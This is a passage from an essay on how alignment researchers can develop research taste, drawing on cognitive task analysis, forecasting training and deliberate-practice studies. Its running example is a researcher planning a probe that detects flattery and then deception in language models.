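Some alignment research consists of conceptual arguments, which experiments can't test. For these, Baig and colleagues point to *A Dataset of Rated Conceptual Arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which uses expert ratings where no ground truth is available. A learner could rate the same arguments and compare her scores with the experts', but she would learn more from an expert who named the premise or step that fails. She could then check that objection herself, which she can't do with a score of 2 out of 5.

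### Citations and later usefulness

For almost any published paper, citations provide an answer to check a judgment against. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* turned them into exercises by pairing papers and asking which had more citations relative to comparable work. Its judge model was given only the titles and abstracts. People could practise on the same pairs and get each answer immediately, because the citations have already accumulated.

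But citations track popularity. A paper can attract them because it offers a convenient dataset or because many people want to argue with it, while a careful negative result that saves several teams from a dead end may attract few. *TastyBench* reports its makers' suspicion that citations are a flawed proxy for taste.

Later usefulness, such as whether a developer adopted a method and it made the model safer, is closer to what alignment researchers care about, but it is slow to appear and hard to define. *IdeaTaste* records research choices, which show only that people took up an idea, not whether it did any good.

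Old cases can also shorten the wait for feedback. A mentor can take several proposals from three years ago, remove the names, and ask the learner which one turned out to be useful and why. But the learner may already know the answer, and hindsight can distort the mentor's view of what was foreseeable.

### Whether learners would only learn to conform

Someone who practises until her judgments match those of experts may have learned to recognise good research, or only what those experts like. This matters a lot in a young field, where a few senior people could pass a shared mistake on to everyone they train.

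TASTE provides some support for this worry. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' past ratings, some models scored higher, but often by inferring which techniques each researcher favoured. One model, for example, predicted a researcher's next score using the low ratings that researcher had given to proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data. A student who wants a mentor's approval could easily learn to predict the mentor's preferences in the same way.

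The researchers' preferences may also have been biased. They tended to favour proposals that AI models rated as more novel and less tractable. That could be good judgment, since important work is often hard, but Si and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt excitement about a project that nobody has tried. A student trained on these preferences would learn to favour the same kinds of proposals without finding out whether doing so helps.

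Experts who agree 53% of the time barely share a taste that students could conform to, so the more realistic danger is that a student copies one mentor. Learning from several mentors who disagree makes such copying harder, especially if the mentors explain their reasons.

Disagreeing with the research community isn't a sign of good taste either. In a blinded study reported in *IdeaTaste*, experts judged AI proposals that didn't match later research to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also didn't match it. But because the judges were experts, they may have marked down ideas that were merely unfamiliar.

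A mentor can check for conformity by training a learner on expert preferences and then testing her on pairs of methods with known experimental results. If training makes her agree with the experts more often but predict results no better, she has mostly learned to conform. This could easily happen, because the experts in Wen and colleagues' study predicted results no better than chance. None of these studies ran such a test on people.

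### What to train first

A reasonable rule is to start with a judgment that the learner makes often, that an experiment can settle within about a week, and that someone can already make more accurately than by simple guessing. The first two requirements give the learner enough practice and feedback, and the third is a check that there is something to learn.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of experimental taste includes a way to check whether a research problem makes a good exercise. For each problem, they wrote a deliberately naive solution and had at least two human experts attempt the problem with the same computing budget. If the experts can't beat the naive solution, the problem is probably a poor exercise. If they can, the learner can compare her own score with both results.

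Under the rule, most newcomers would start by learning to judge whether a difference between runs is real and whether a planned experiment will give a clear answer. This also fits Neel Nanda's advice to learn from short feedback loops before long ones. They can then learn to choose between proposals, using experimental results if available, and otherwise the reasons given by several experts.

Choosing a research agenda comes last, because nobody can get much scored practice at it. But an agenda usually depends on smaller claims that people can test sooner. If a researcher wants to spend three years on a monitoring technique because she expects it to keep working as models grow, she can predict how well it will work on a larger model that already exists, then test her prediction.

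## Writing the mental model down

A researcher can test the claims behind her agenda only if she knows what they are, but asking her for a list often fails to reveal them. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that when experts explain their work unaided, they leave out important steps and get others wrong. Psychologists therefore use a family of interview and observation methods called *cognitive task analysis* to find out what skilled people notice, know and decide while they work.

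Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one of these, the *critical decision method*, in the 1980s. The interviewer asks a fire commander about one difficult fire, rather than how he makes decisions in general, and goes over it several times. The commander tells the story, and they build a timeline together. At each decision, she asks what he saw, what he expected and what else he considered. Finally, she changes the facts and asks what he would have done then.

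Asking people about their real work can reveal causes that nobody had guessed. *Macrocognition* describes a series of railway crashes in which train drivers failed to stop at signals. The obvious explanation was inattention, and one remedy was a programme called "Keep the Focus". Investigators who interviewed drivers and watched them work found that each signal had several lights, including a red one that was always on, so seeing red gave a driver no information.

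### A procedure for researchers

Suppose a researcher has given up on using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is flattering its user. A colleague can use that decision to draw out her mental model in four steps.

1. Pick a real decision that could have gone the other way. "Why did you drop the flattery probe?" will get a more useful answer than "How do you choose projects?"
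2. Reconstruct what she noticed, in order, from notes, plots and messages. She remembers that the probe was inaccurate. Her messages say that it was fairly accurate, but that it flagged almost every conversation about a user's own poems, even when the model had been blunt.
3. Ask what would have changed the choice. She says she would have continued if the probe had separated flattering replies from honest ones about the same poem.
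4. Write down the claims, causal links, predictions and doubts. She claims that probes often learn the topic of a conversation instead of the model's behaviour. The causal link is that models flatter people more often about their own work, so the topic alone predicts the label. She predicts that a probe trained on pairs of replies to the same poem will flag fewer honest ones. Her doubt is that she has seen this in only one model.

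The third step also helps catch reasons that sound good but didn't affect the decision. If she would have dropped even a perfect probe because a better job came along, her beliefs about probes don't explain why she dropped it.

### Teaching experts' models to other people

People who sort day-old chicks by sex are a standard example of experts who can't explain their skill. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* cites a 1987 study in which Biederman and Shiffrar closely analyzed what these experts look at and used the analysis to write a short lesson. The lesson brought novices close to expert performance. So some knowledge that looks tacit can be put into words, though a chick's anatomy changes much less than AI models do.

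In pooled results from controlled studies, lessons based on cognitive task analysis outperformed other lessons by about 0.87 standard deviations, enough to place an average learner above roughly 80% of the comparison group. The effect varied a lot with the method of analysis and the training context. Feldon and Stowe add that earlier trials could not separate two possible causes, because the lessons differed in both their design and the source of their content.

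ShadowBox, a training method that Neil Hintze of the New York City Fire Department devised in 2008, is easier to copy. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how it works. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and writes down what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed. If the experts can't agree, the trainee sees the minority view too.

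Hintze tested this on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the officers who had seen the experts' answers averaged 86.9 points for how closely they matched the experts, against 73.6 for the others. He did not adjust for how well each group did at the start.

Klein and Borders ran a similar trial with US Marines, using scenarios about dealing with civilians. The 29 Marines who got feedback agreed with the experts' first choice 46% of the time in the first scenario and 59% in the fourth. Another 31 Marines did the same scenarios and wrote down their reasons but never saw the experts' answers. They agreed with the experts 44% of the time in the fourth scenario, and 17 of the 31 did worse than they had in the first. Three hours of writing down reasons did not, by itself, bring them closer to the experts.

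The trial measured only the Marines' agreement with experts. The researchers had started with eight experts and dropped five because their answers didn't fit the approach the programme wanted to teach, which was to build trust with civilians. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know whether better agreement leads to better work on the job. The Marines also saw the experts' rankings and reasons together, so the rankings alone might have produced the whole gain. Testing that would require a third group that saw only the rankings.

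In a second trial, 30 soldiers used tablets and finished in 47 minutes on average. Their agreement rose from 48% to 58%, but ten of them got worse and there was no comparison group. Doctors in Scotland have since adapted the method, using videos of experienced colleagues. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 40 sessions, but its evidence is mostly learners' comments. Instructors did notice that trainees openly disagreed with the expert in the video, whereas criticising another trainee can be awkward.

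A mentor could build a ShadowBox exercise from an old alignment project by stopping the story at three points and asking which experiment to run next. Because safety researchers agree so little about proposals, the minority views would matter more than they did for the Marines.

### How alignment researchers have done it

Interviews can also show how much the models in a field differ. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and the experts were split on many important questions. A newcomer who interviews only one of them could easily mistake that person's model for the field's.

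Mark Xu, an alignment theorist, sees turning intuition into an explicit rule as the research itself. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, he describes designing an algorithm as a cycle. He decides what should happen in some realistic cases, then in cases simple enough to work through by hand. He writes a general rule that gives those answers, then looks for a case where it gives a bad one. Xu reasons that if a person can solve every case by intuition, her intuition must follow some rule, which she can extract by making the intuition more precise. One question he suggests for this is why two very similar cases should have different answers.

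One of Xu's cases involves an AI system that should report whether a diamond is in a room with two cameras. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. "Both cameras show a diamond" is a bad rule for the report, because someone may have hacked both. Xu also asks whether "the diamond is there and nobody has hacked either camera" would be an acceptable rule. A researcher who wrote only that the system should tell the truth about the diamond might never consider that question.

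He then supposes that any hack affects both cameras. The diamond and the hack now have the same effect on the pictures, so nothing in this simplified case distinguishes them. This narrows his question to what the simplified case leaves out.

Xu also advises asking what you hope to learn before starting a computation, and expects concrete progress within days or weeks. A commenter objects that this advice would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle* and ruled out much of the work Faraday did on electricity because it seemed fun. Xu presents his method as one of several, but the objection is a good reason not to make researchers justify every exploratory experiment. A researcher can write "I don't know why this interests me" under doubts.

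In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda explains that he mostly builds his models by borrowing other people's. He asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI, then repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong. He likes this because correcting someone is much easier than teaching them, and because he notices his own confusion when he tries to restate an argument. He also asks researchers for their cruxes, the beliefs that, if changed, would change what they work on. For working alone, he suggests spending an hour writing the case for AI safety in a blank document, then attacking whatever seems confusing or wrong.

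Nanda distinguishes the beliefs he reaches by his own reasoning from those he holds after considering other people's opinions. In his example, ten good researchers disagree, so he should give each view a 10% chance of being right. But he would get more done by picking one of them at random and fully adopting their views while he works. A written model can therefore be a working assumption that the researcher thinks is probably wrong. It should also mark the claims the researcher has taken on trust, since Nanda found that even his more detailed arguments relied on other people at several steps.

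He warns that the pressure to form his own views made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field. He developed his views mostly while doing research and talking to people. A mentor who demands a complete written model before letting a newcomer start is asking for it too early.

### Working through a proposal to detect deception

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective. Suppose the researcher who dropped the flattery probe now wants to build one that detects deception. She first writes "the probe detects deception", which states only the probe's purpose. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people easily confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how its parts produce the result. So she writes out the causal links the probe depends on: when the model deceives someone,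 its internal activity differs in some consistent way; training on labelled conversations lets the probe find that difference; and the same difference appears in conversations unlike those it was trained on.

The project succeeds only if three claims are true. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Her estimate | Overall chance if she confirms only this claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents deception in a form that a probe can read | 0.7 | 0.30 |
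| The labels isolate deception from topic | 0.5, if the model represents deception readably | 0.42 |
| The probe carries over to new settings | 0.6, if both other claims are true | 0.35 |

Her overall estimate is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.21$$

She may find this surprisingly low, because none of the claims seems unlikely on its own. The estimates are also rough, and if each may be off by as much as 0.1, the true figure could be from 0.12 to 0.34.

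She should test the labels first. If they isolate deception from topic, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the overall chance doubles to 0.42. This assumes that label quality is independent of what happens inside the model, so the 0.7 stays the same. If the labels don't isolate deception, the project as proposed can't succeed. She could collect better labels, but that would be a new project.

Refuting either of the other claims would also end the project, but she thinks the labels are the most likely to fail, and her other tests depend on them. She would train a probe on these labels to find out whether the model represents deception readably. If most of the deceptive conversations are about money, a successful probe may only have learned to recognise conversations about money.

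The test needs little work. She takes 200 conversations, half of them labelled deceptive, and shows a colleague only the user's questions. If the colleague can guess most of the labels, the topics reveal which conversations are labelled deceptive.

Real tests are less decisive than assumed in the table. Suppose good labels would pass this test 90% of the time and bad labels 20%, perhaps because the colleague misses a subtle pattern. After a pass, her estimate for the labels rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and her overall estimate rises to 0.34. After a failure, her overall estimate drops to about 0.05. She could have the result within a day or two, and either one would be enough for her to decide whether to spend the next month on the probe.

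### What people can't report

The procedure depends on people reporting their own thinking, but they can report only part of it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) propose in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud report the information they are attending to in short-term memory. That would explain why chess masters can't list the patterns they recognise.

The critical decision method also relies on memory, and people forget what they were thinking and invent plausible reasons afterwards. Notes and messages from the time help, but it is better to write the model down while making the decision. Asking "what are you looking at?" is also safer than asking "why?", because an explanation may contain thoughts the person didn't have until someone asked. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* reports that thinking aloud leaves accuracy about the same, but having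 to explain changes how people perform, often for the better. A mentor who wants to learn how a student thinks should therefore ask the student to think aloud, and one who wants to improve the student's thinking can ask for explanations.

Describing something can also make people worse at recognising it, an effect called *verbal overshadowing*. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a staged bank robbery, then either described the robber or listed US states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) repeated the experiment in two versions. People who wrote the description straight after the video were only 4 points less likely to pick the robber, but those who wrote it 20 minutes later were 16 points less likely.

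The effect is real, but it depends on timing and concerns recognising faces, which are hard to describe. It is no reason to avoid writing down an argument about labels. It might matter if a researcher describes an odd plot from memory and later uses the description to judge whether a new plot looks the same. She can avoid this by saving the plot.

### Overrating one's own explanations

People also think they understand mechanisms better than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves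 again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

Experts can have the illusion too. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more education judged their understanding accurately on some topics but overrated it in the field they had studied.

Trying to explain something makes people less overconfident, which is one reason to write models down, but people can't tell from the loss of confidence where the gap in their understanding is. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. The ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. In later experiments, which included a comparison group that explained nothing,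 trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they knew how snow forms. A researcher who feels less certain after writing out her model may feel less certain about everything. To find the gap, she needs to look for a causal link she couldn't fill in, or a question her explanation should answer but doesn't.

Correct predictions can also hide a gap in understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most likely. He calculated the right answer but gave a wrong reason for it, and the same reasoning would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) replies that scientists can expose such illusions with formal models and preregistration (recording predictions and planned analyses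 before seeing the data).

The researcher with the deception probe can do both on a small scale. Before testing the probe, she writes down what it should do in conversations where her explanation and a rival one predict different results. If the probe has learned to recognise deception, it should flag a lie about gardening and not an honest answer about fraud. If it has learned to recognise topics associated with deception, it should do the opposite, however accurate it was on the original conversations.

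## Practising with predictions, mentors and fast feedback

When the researcher with the deception probe writes down how she expects it to respond to a lie about gardening, she gets the result within a day or so and learns something about her own judgment as well as about the probe. Neel Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network. Intuition starts out poor and improves with examples, but research provides few of them, so a learner has to find more examples or learn more from each one. Five exercises can help, and they differ mainly in how long the learner waits for an answer.

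### Predicting experiments and papers

Before running an experiment, the learner writes down a prediction that could turn out false, how likely she thinks it is, and why. For example, she might give a probability of 0.8 that the probe will flag fewer than 10 of 50 honest replies, because the new labels no longer depend on topic. "The probe will work fairly well" is too vague to test, because she could call almost any result a success.

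She can score these predictions with the Brier score, just as Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Suppose she gives three results probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first comes true:

$$\frac{(0.8-1)^2 + (0.6-0)^2 + (0.3-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09}{3} \approx 0.163$$

That beats the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Forecasting tournaments often use a version of the score that is twice as large because it also adds the squared gap for the event not happening. In that version, she scores 0.327, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0.5.

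Three predictions are too few to reveal much about her judgment. If her probabilities were exactly right, her score would average about 0.20 on predictions like these, but luck would typically move her score on three of them by about 0.11 in either direction. With thirty, luck would still move it by about 0.03.

Writing down the reason for a prediction makes the exercise more informative. A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, a 2023 essay on training people to think better, points out that feedback can be fast or slow, noisy or clean, and rich or poor. Learning only whether a prediction came true is poor feedback, but someone who wrote out her reasoning can check every step of it against the result. If the probe flags only 4 honest replies because it flags almost nothing, the learner gets a good score but finds out that her reason was wrong.

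If the researcher predicts only results she is already sure of, her score improves but she learns nothing. She can avoid this by predicting the result of every run that takes more than an hour. She should also decide in advance what counts as a failed run, or she will be tempted to blame a bug whenever her prediction is wrong.

A learner can get results from published papers much faster than from her own experiments. Nanda recommends predicting a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading about them. An abstract usually reveals the main result, so it helps if a colleague picks the paper and tells the learner only the question and the method. She then writes down which method she expects performed best, by how much, and which missing comparison would worry her most.

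The main problem is that journals and conferences mostly publish methods that work. If nine in ten published methods beat their baselines, someone who always gives the new method a 90% chance will score 0.09 without thinking about the paper. It is better to predict how large the improvement was, which of the paper's own variants did best, or whether the result held on a second dataset. Nanda also warns that newcomers tend to assume everything in a paper was done for a good reason. Even great papers contain flaws, so when a learner's prediction disagrees with the paper, the paper is sometimes wrong.

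### Using a mentor's judgment

A mentor can answer questions that no quick experiment would settle. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the learner writes down which one she expects the mentor to choose and why. She keeps her prediction to herself until the mentor answers, so it doesn't influence the answer. If the mentor chooses the other experiment, she asks what she missed and paraphrases the explanation to check that she has understood it, as Nanda does when he borrows other researchers' models.

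She should record the mentor's reasons as well as the choice, and count a correct prediction as a miss if her reason differed from the mentor's. Suppose she expected the mentor to choose experiment A over experiment B because A needed fewer resources, but the mentor chose A because B would have given the same result under both hypotheses. If she recorded only the choice, she would count this as a success and miss the lesson. She may also learn only the mentor's preferences, so she should sometimes run an experiment to settle a disagreement that remains after they discuss it.

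Chris Olah applies the same idea to whole projects. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the learner writes a list of research ideas and a mentor rates each one from 1 to 10. They then discuss any ratings the learner still disagrees with after thinking them over. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was probably the most useful of his exercises, because the mentor's rating is a quick substitute for doing the entire project.

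The learner should rate the ideas and give a reason for each rating before she sees the mentor's ratings. It is better to compare how the two of them ranked the ideas than to compare their scores, because people use rating scales differently. A mentor who never goes above 6 may like an idea as much as a learner who gives it an 8. The learner should also ask how sure the mentor is of each rating. She should give more weight to a confident 3 for an idea that failed in the mentor's own lab than to an offhand 3 for one in a field the mentor hardly knows.

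Some of the ideas will get a better test later, when other researchers try them. Olah notes that people who brainstorm a lot have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so others will try some of the rest. It can hurt to see somebody else publish your idea, but you get feedback on it without doing the work. John Schulman writes in *How to do research* that researchers develop taste in problems by watching which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. He says that researchers ignore some ideas because they are too complicated, too fragile, or too small an improvement. A learner can predict whether an idea will prosper or be forgotten, and check a year later.

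This method makes ideas look better than they are, because researchers publish more of their successes than their failures. If one team made the learner's idea work and three others gave up on it, she may hear only about the success. She can correct some of this bias by asking people in the field what they tried and abandoned.

### Reviewing finished projects

The slowest exercise is to review a finished project and ask which decisions were good. Nanda suggests asking whether each outcome came from luck, the researcher's execution or her judgment. To answer, she needs a log, written as she made each decision, of the options she considered, what she expected and what would have changed her mind. Without one, she is likely to remember the outcome as more predictable than it was, as radiologists did with old mammograms.

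A researcher should choose which projects to review before she knows how they end, for instance by reviewing every third one. People tend to review their failures, and someone who reviews only failures will find many bad decisions without learning how often the same decisions worked. A cautious researcher may then conclude that she takes too many risks, even though her successful projects were just as risky.

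A careful review can suggest a rule, such as "check the labels before training a probe", but it gives her only one or two cases a year, so she needs the faster exercises to test the rule.

### What an hour of forecasting training achieved

The best controlled evidence that teaching can improve predictions comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2015, its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned them to either a training module that took less than an hour or no training.

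| Tournament year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 (probability), 113 (scenarios) | 152 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

In the probability module, people learned to start from a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in those cases. They also learned to average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. An alignment researcher could start from the last twenty times her team tried a new training method and count how often it beat the old one.

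The scenario module in the first year is the part most like writing down a mental model. It taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. It improved forecasts about as much as the probability module did. This is some of the best evidence that making a model explicit helps, but the scenario module also taught rules for keeping probabilities consistent and setting sensible ranges, so the improvement may have come from those rules.

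Later results are less encouraging for explicit models. From the third year, the training also covered political science, such as identifying the key players and considering the influence of international institutions. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used in their written explanations. Forecasts were more accurate when explained with a comparison class, but not when explained with the political principles. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference. Still, it gives a researcher a reason to write down how often similar experiments worked before she writes a detailed explanation of why this one will.

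The project also looked at practice, which it had not assigned at random. Forecasters with experience from an earlier year were no more accurate than new ones. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in three of the four years. In the first and third years, trained people seemed to be more accurate partly because they made more forecasts. But people who frequently update a forecast also use newer information, which improves their score even if they have learned nothing.

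The main result also has a weakness, because the analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who kept going, the groups were no longer strictly comparable. Still, the improvement appeared in all four years, with different questions and revised modules, which is a good result for an hour of teaching. The trial did not test researchers predicting their own results, so it does not show whether the improvement carries over to predicting experiments.

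### How far practice goes

Anders Ericsson used the term *deliberate practice* for concentrated work on a particular weakness, with feedback and usually under a teacher. In chess, solving endgame puzzles is closer to this than just playing games.

*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) compared these activities in 44,213 players on the website Chess.com. The players spent more than 90% of their time on games, but time spent on activities resembling deliberate practice was associated with 3.61 times as much rating improvement as time spent on games. Players chose whether to solve puzzles, so those who did may have been keener to improve. The ratio might also shrink if players switched most of their time to puzzles, because they presumably need some games to learn how to use what they practise.

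Differences in practice still leave most differences in skill unexplained. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sports, around 5% in education, and about 1% or less in professions. Defenders of deliberate practice reply that such analyses count a lot of ordinary experience as practice. The figure for professions may also be low because performance there is hard to measure. Even if these objections are right, the findings don't support the idea that anyone can acquire excellent research taste by putting in enough hours.

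Far transfer, meaning improvement in skills unlike the trained ones, is an even bigger obstacle. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of programmes such as memory training, chess lessons, music lessons and video games. People got better at the trained tasks and sometimes at similar ones, which is called near transfer. But once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and unpublished results, the average benefit for distant skills was about zero. The perceptual training that helped novices read X-rays was also a case of near transfer. A learner should therefore practise on decisions as close as possible to the ones she wants to improve.

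### Arnold's physics puzzles

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, has tried to get around this limit. He wants to train "research taste in novel domains", particularly for alignment research. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, he traces the idea to 2021, when a colleague suggested that alignment researchers should first prove themselves in a field like physics, where others can tell whether they are thinking well. Many objected that this would take months or years away from more important work. Arnold wondered whether researchers could do a much faster version by solving hard problems in three very different fields.

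He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, he describes the exercise as three nested loops:

1. Work on a puzzle until you are 95% sure of the answer, check it, and then work out how you could have solved it better. Arnold graded himself mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think.
2. Check whether you are getting better at the puzzles.
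3. Check whether you are getting better at your job, and look for exercises closer to the problems you face there.

Arnold chose physics puzzles because he could start at once, though he doesn't think they are the best exercise. He considers the feedback loop the main product. A person begins with puzzles that have clear answers, works backwards from the vague problems in her job, and tries to design exercises that fall between the two.

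Arnold also sketched a controlled study. A large group would solve hard problems from several fields in random order and predict whether each approach would work. If the training transferred, people who met a problem late in the programme would do better on it than people who met it early. A control group would skip most of the programme. This would be an unusually direct test of far transfer, but it would take up much of the time of many capable people, and Arnold had not run it when he later reviewed the essay. By then he thought it was more important for people to track whether the training helped them in their own work, because a trial measures only the average effect. But without a comparison group, a person who improves over a year can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

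In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (September 2024), Arnold writes that he needed 40 hours of practice to beat a reflex game he had struggled with for eight years. The habits he found most useful, both in the exercises and at work, include taking naps, writing things down when a problem is too big to hold in your head, asking what your goal is, and having at least three plans or hypotheses you actually believe in.

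Arnold also reports that, at first, he would feel fairly sure of a physics answer, run out of ideas for checking it, and look it up. He was wrong more often than right. Later he learned to recognise when his model was clear enough that any other answer would surprise him. He still made mistakes, but he could tell when part of his model was vague. A researcher can try this by noting, next to each probability, whether she would be surprised to be wrong or has just run out of objections. Her scores will show whether her predictions are more accurate in the first case.

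Several LessWrong readers doubted that the programme could work. One said that experiments provide little support for general thinking skills that transfer to everything. Arnold agreed that this was among the strongest objections, but compared the programme's skills to arithmetic. Arithmetic doesn't help with unrelated tasks, but people can use it wherever there is something to count, provided they also learn to notice such situations. He thinks that noticing confusion and keeping several hypotheses in mind work the same way. This claim is plausible and more modest than general transfer, but it still needs evidence that people who learn to notice confusion in physics puzzles also notice it in their research.

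Another commenter thought Arnold had understated the effort. He could name only two people who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through this kind of practice, the alignment researchers Nate Soares and Alex Turner. He estimated that it takes one or two years of full-time work, spread over three to five years and including a lot of technical study. If that is right, a two-day workshop can introduce the habits but won't produce most of the benefit.

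The most serious objection for alignment came from a commenter, who argued that the hard part of early science is finding the question, whereas a physics puzzle supplies both the question and a known answer. When Darwin set out on his voyage, he assumed that species were permanent, and quick feedback on that assumption would not obviously have led him to ask how they change. People doing such work may have to stay confused for years, often without being able to explain their confusion to anyone. The commenter worried that a culture of fast feedback would push them to replace the confusing problem with a neater one they can measure.

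Arnold replied that he was talking about training, and that researchers shouldn't choose their actual projects by how quickly they get feedback. He thinks many people already drift towards experiments on current models because progress is easier to show there. Better exercises might help them with open-ended problems, where they otherwise have to follow their curiosity for years and hope their taste is good. He also said he would probably give up if six months of work produced nothing much better than physics puzzles.

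A third participant suspected that practice on solved problems mostly helps with other solved problems, but then offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample, since he constantly ran quick experiments and was also extremely good at finding new questions. Darwin also tried to predict the rock formations he would see before he reached them, which may have sharpened his eye for small differences. These cases suggest that fast feedback and good questions can go together, but two famous scientists are weak evidence about how training affects other people.

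The objection also applies to most of the exercises in the first half of the list. A learner who predicts the results of experiments and papers starts with a question somebody has already asked. Writing her own list of project ideas gives her some practice at finding questions, but a mentor's rating is much less reliable feedback than an experimental result. She could also log several questions that an odd result raises before choosing which to pursue, and check later whether the ones she passed over became important.

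### Answering before asking an AI model

An AI model will give a learner an opinion on any experiment within seconds. This makes feedback easy to get, but it also lets her skip the judgment she is trying to practise.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that even experienced people can lose skill this way. Four colonoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

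The doctors may have come to rely on the tool to direct their attention. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. One study of one visual task can't establish that researchers lose judgment when they use AI.

Newcomers risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. In a randomised experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken alone. Another group used a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and scored about the same on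 the exam as students who had practised without AI.

Arnold's experience is more positive. He calls ChatGPT a "gamechanger" for his programming because whenever he was stuck, he could ask it what to do next and keep going. He believes he has since gained skills that don't depend on it. But he was also pair programming with colleagues who explained their thinking, so it is hard to know how much of his improvement came from ChatGPT.

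The easiest precaution is for the learner to write down her prediction and her reason for it before she asks a model, so that the first attempt is her own. She can then ask the model to find the weakest step in her reasoning. She should also do some whole exercises without AI, because work she did with a model's help doesn't show what she can do alone. Losing some unaided skill may be acceptable if she will always have a better model available, as it was with long division. The loss is harder to accept when her job is to judge whether the model's own research is sound, because she then needs some judgment that doesn't come from the model.

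### A four-week schedule

The following schedule takes about two to four hours a week on top of normal research. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with the exercises that give the fastest feedback and adds one kind of exercise at a time. Throughout, the learner writes her own answer before consulting a model.

| Week | Exercises | Friday review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict about ten results of her own experiments, with a probability and reason for each | Score the predictions and compare them with answering 0.5 every time |
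| 2 | Predict ten more results, starting each from a comparison class. Predict the results of three papers | Reread the reasons behind the two worst predictions and find the step that failed |
| 3 | Predict ten more results. Predict a mentor's answers to five real questions | Explain the mentor's reasoning back to them and choose one disagreement to settle with an experiment |
| 4 | Predict ten more results. Rank ten project ideas and have the mentor rate them separately | Discuss the three largest disagreements. Review one finished project, chosen in week 1, from its log |

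Someone whose experiments take weeks won't have ten results of her own to predict, but she can predict intermediate measurements or a colleague's runs. A self-taught researcher without a mentor can trade lists of ideas with a peer and use more papers in week 3.

At the end of the month, she will have about forty scored predictions of experimental results. She can sort them by probability and look for large errors, such as results she considered 80% likely that happened only half the time. If she finds one, she can lower similar probabilities the next month and see whether her score improves. She should also review what each exercise taught her. If she predicted all her mentor's answers correctly, for example, she needs harder questions or a different mentor.

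## Criticising the model: which practices transfer

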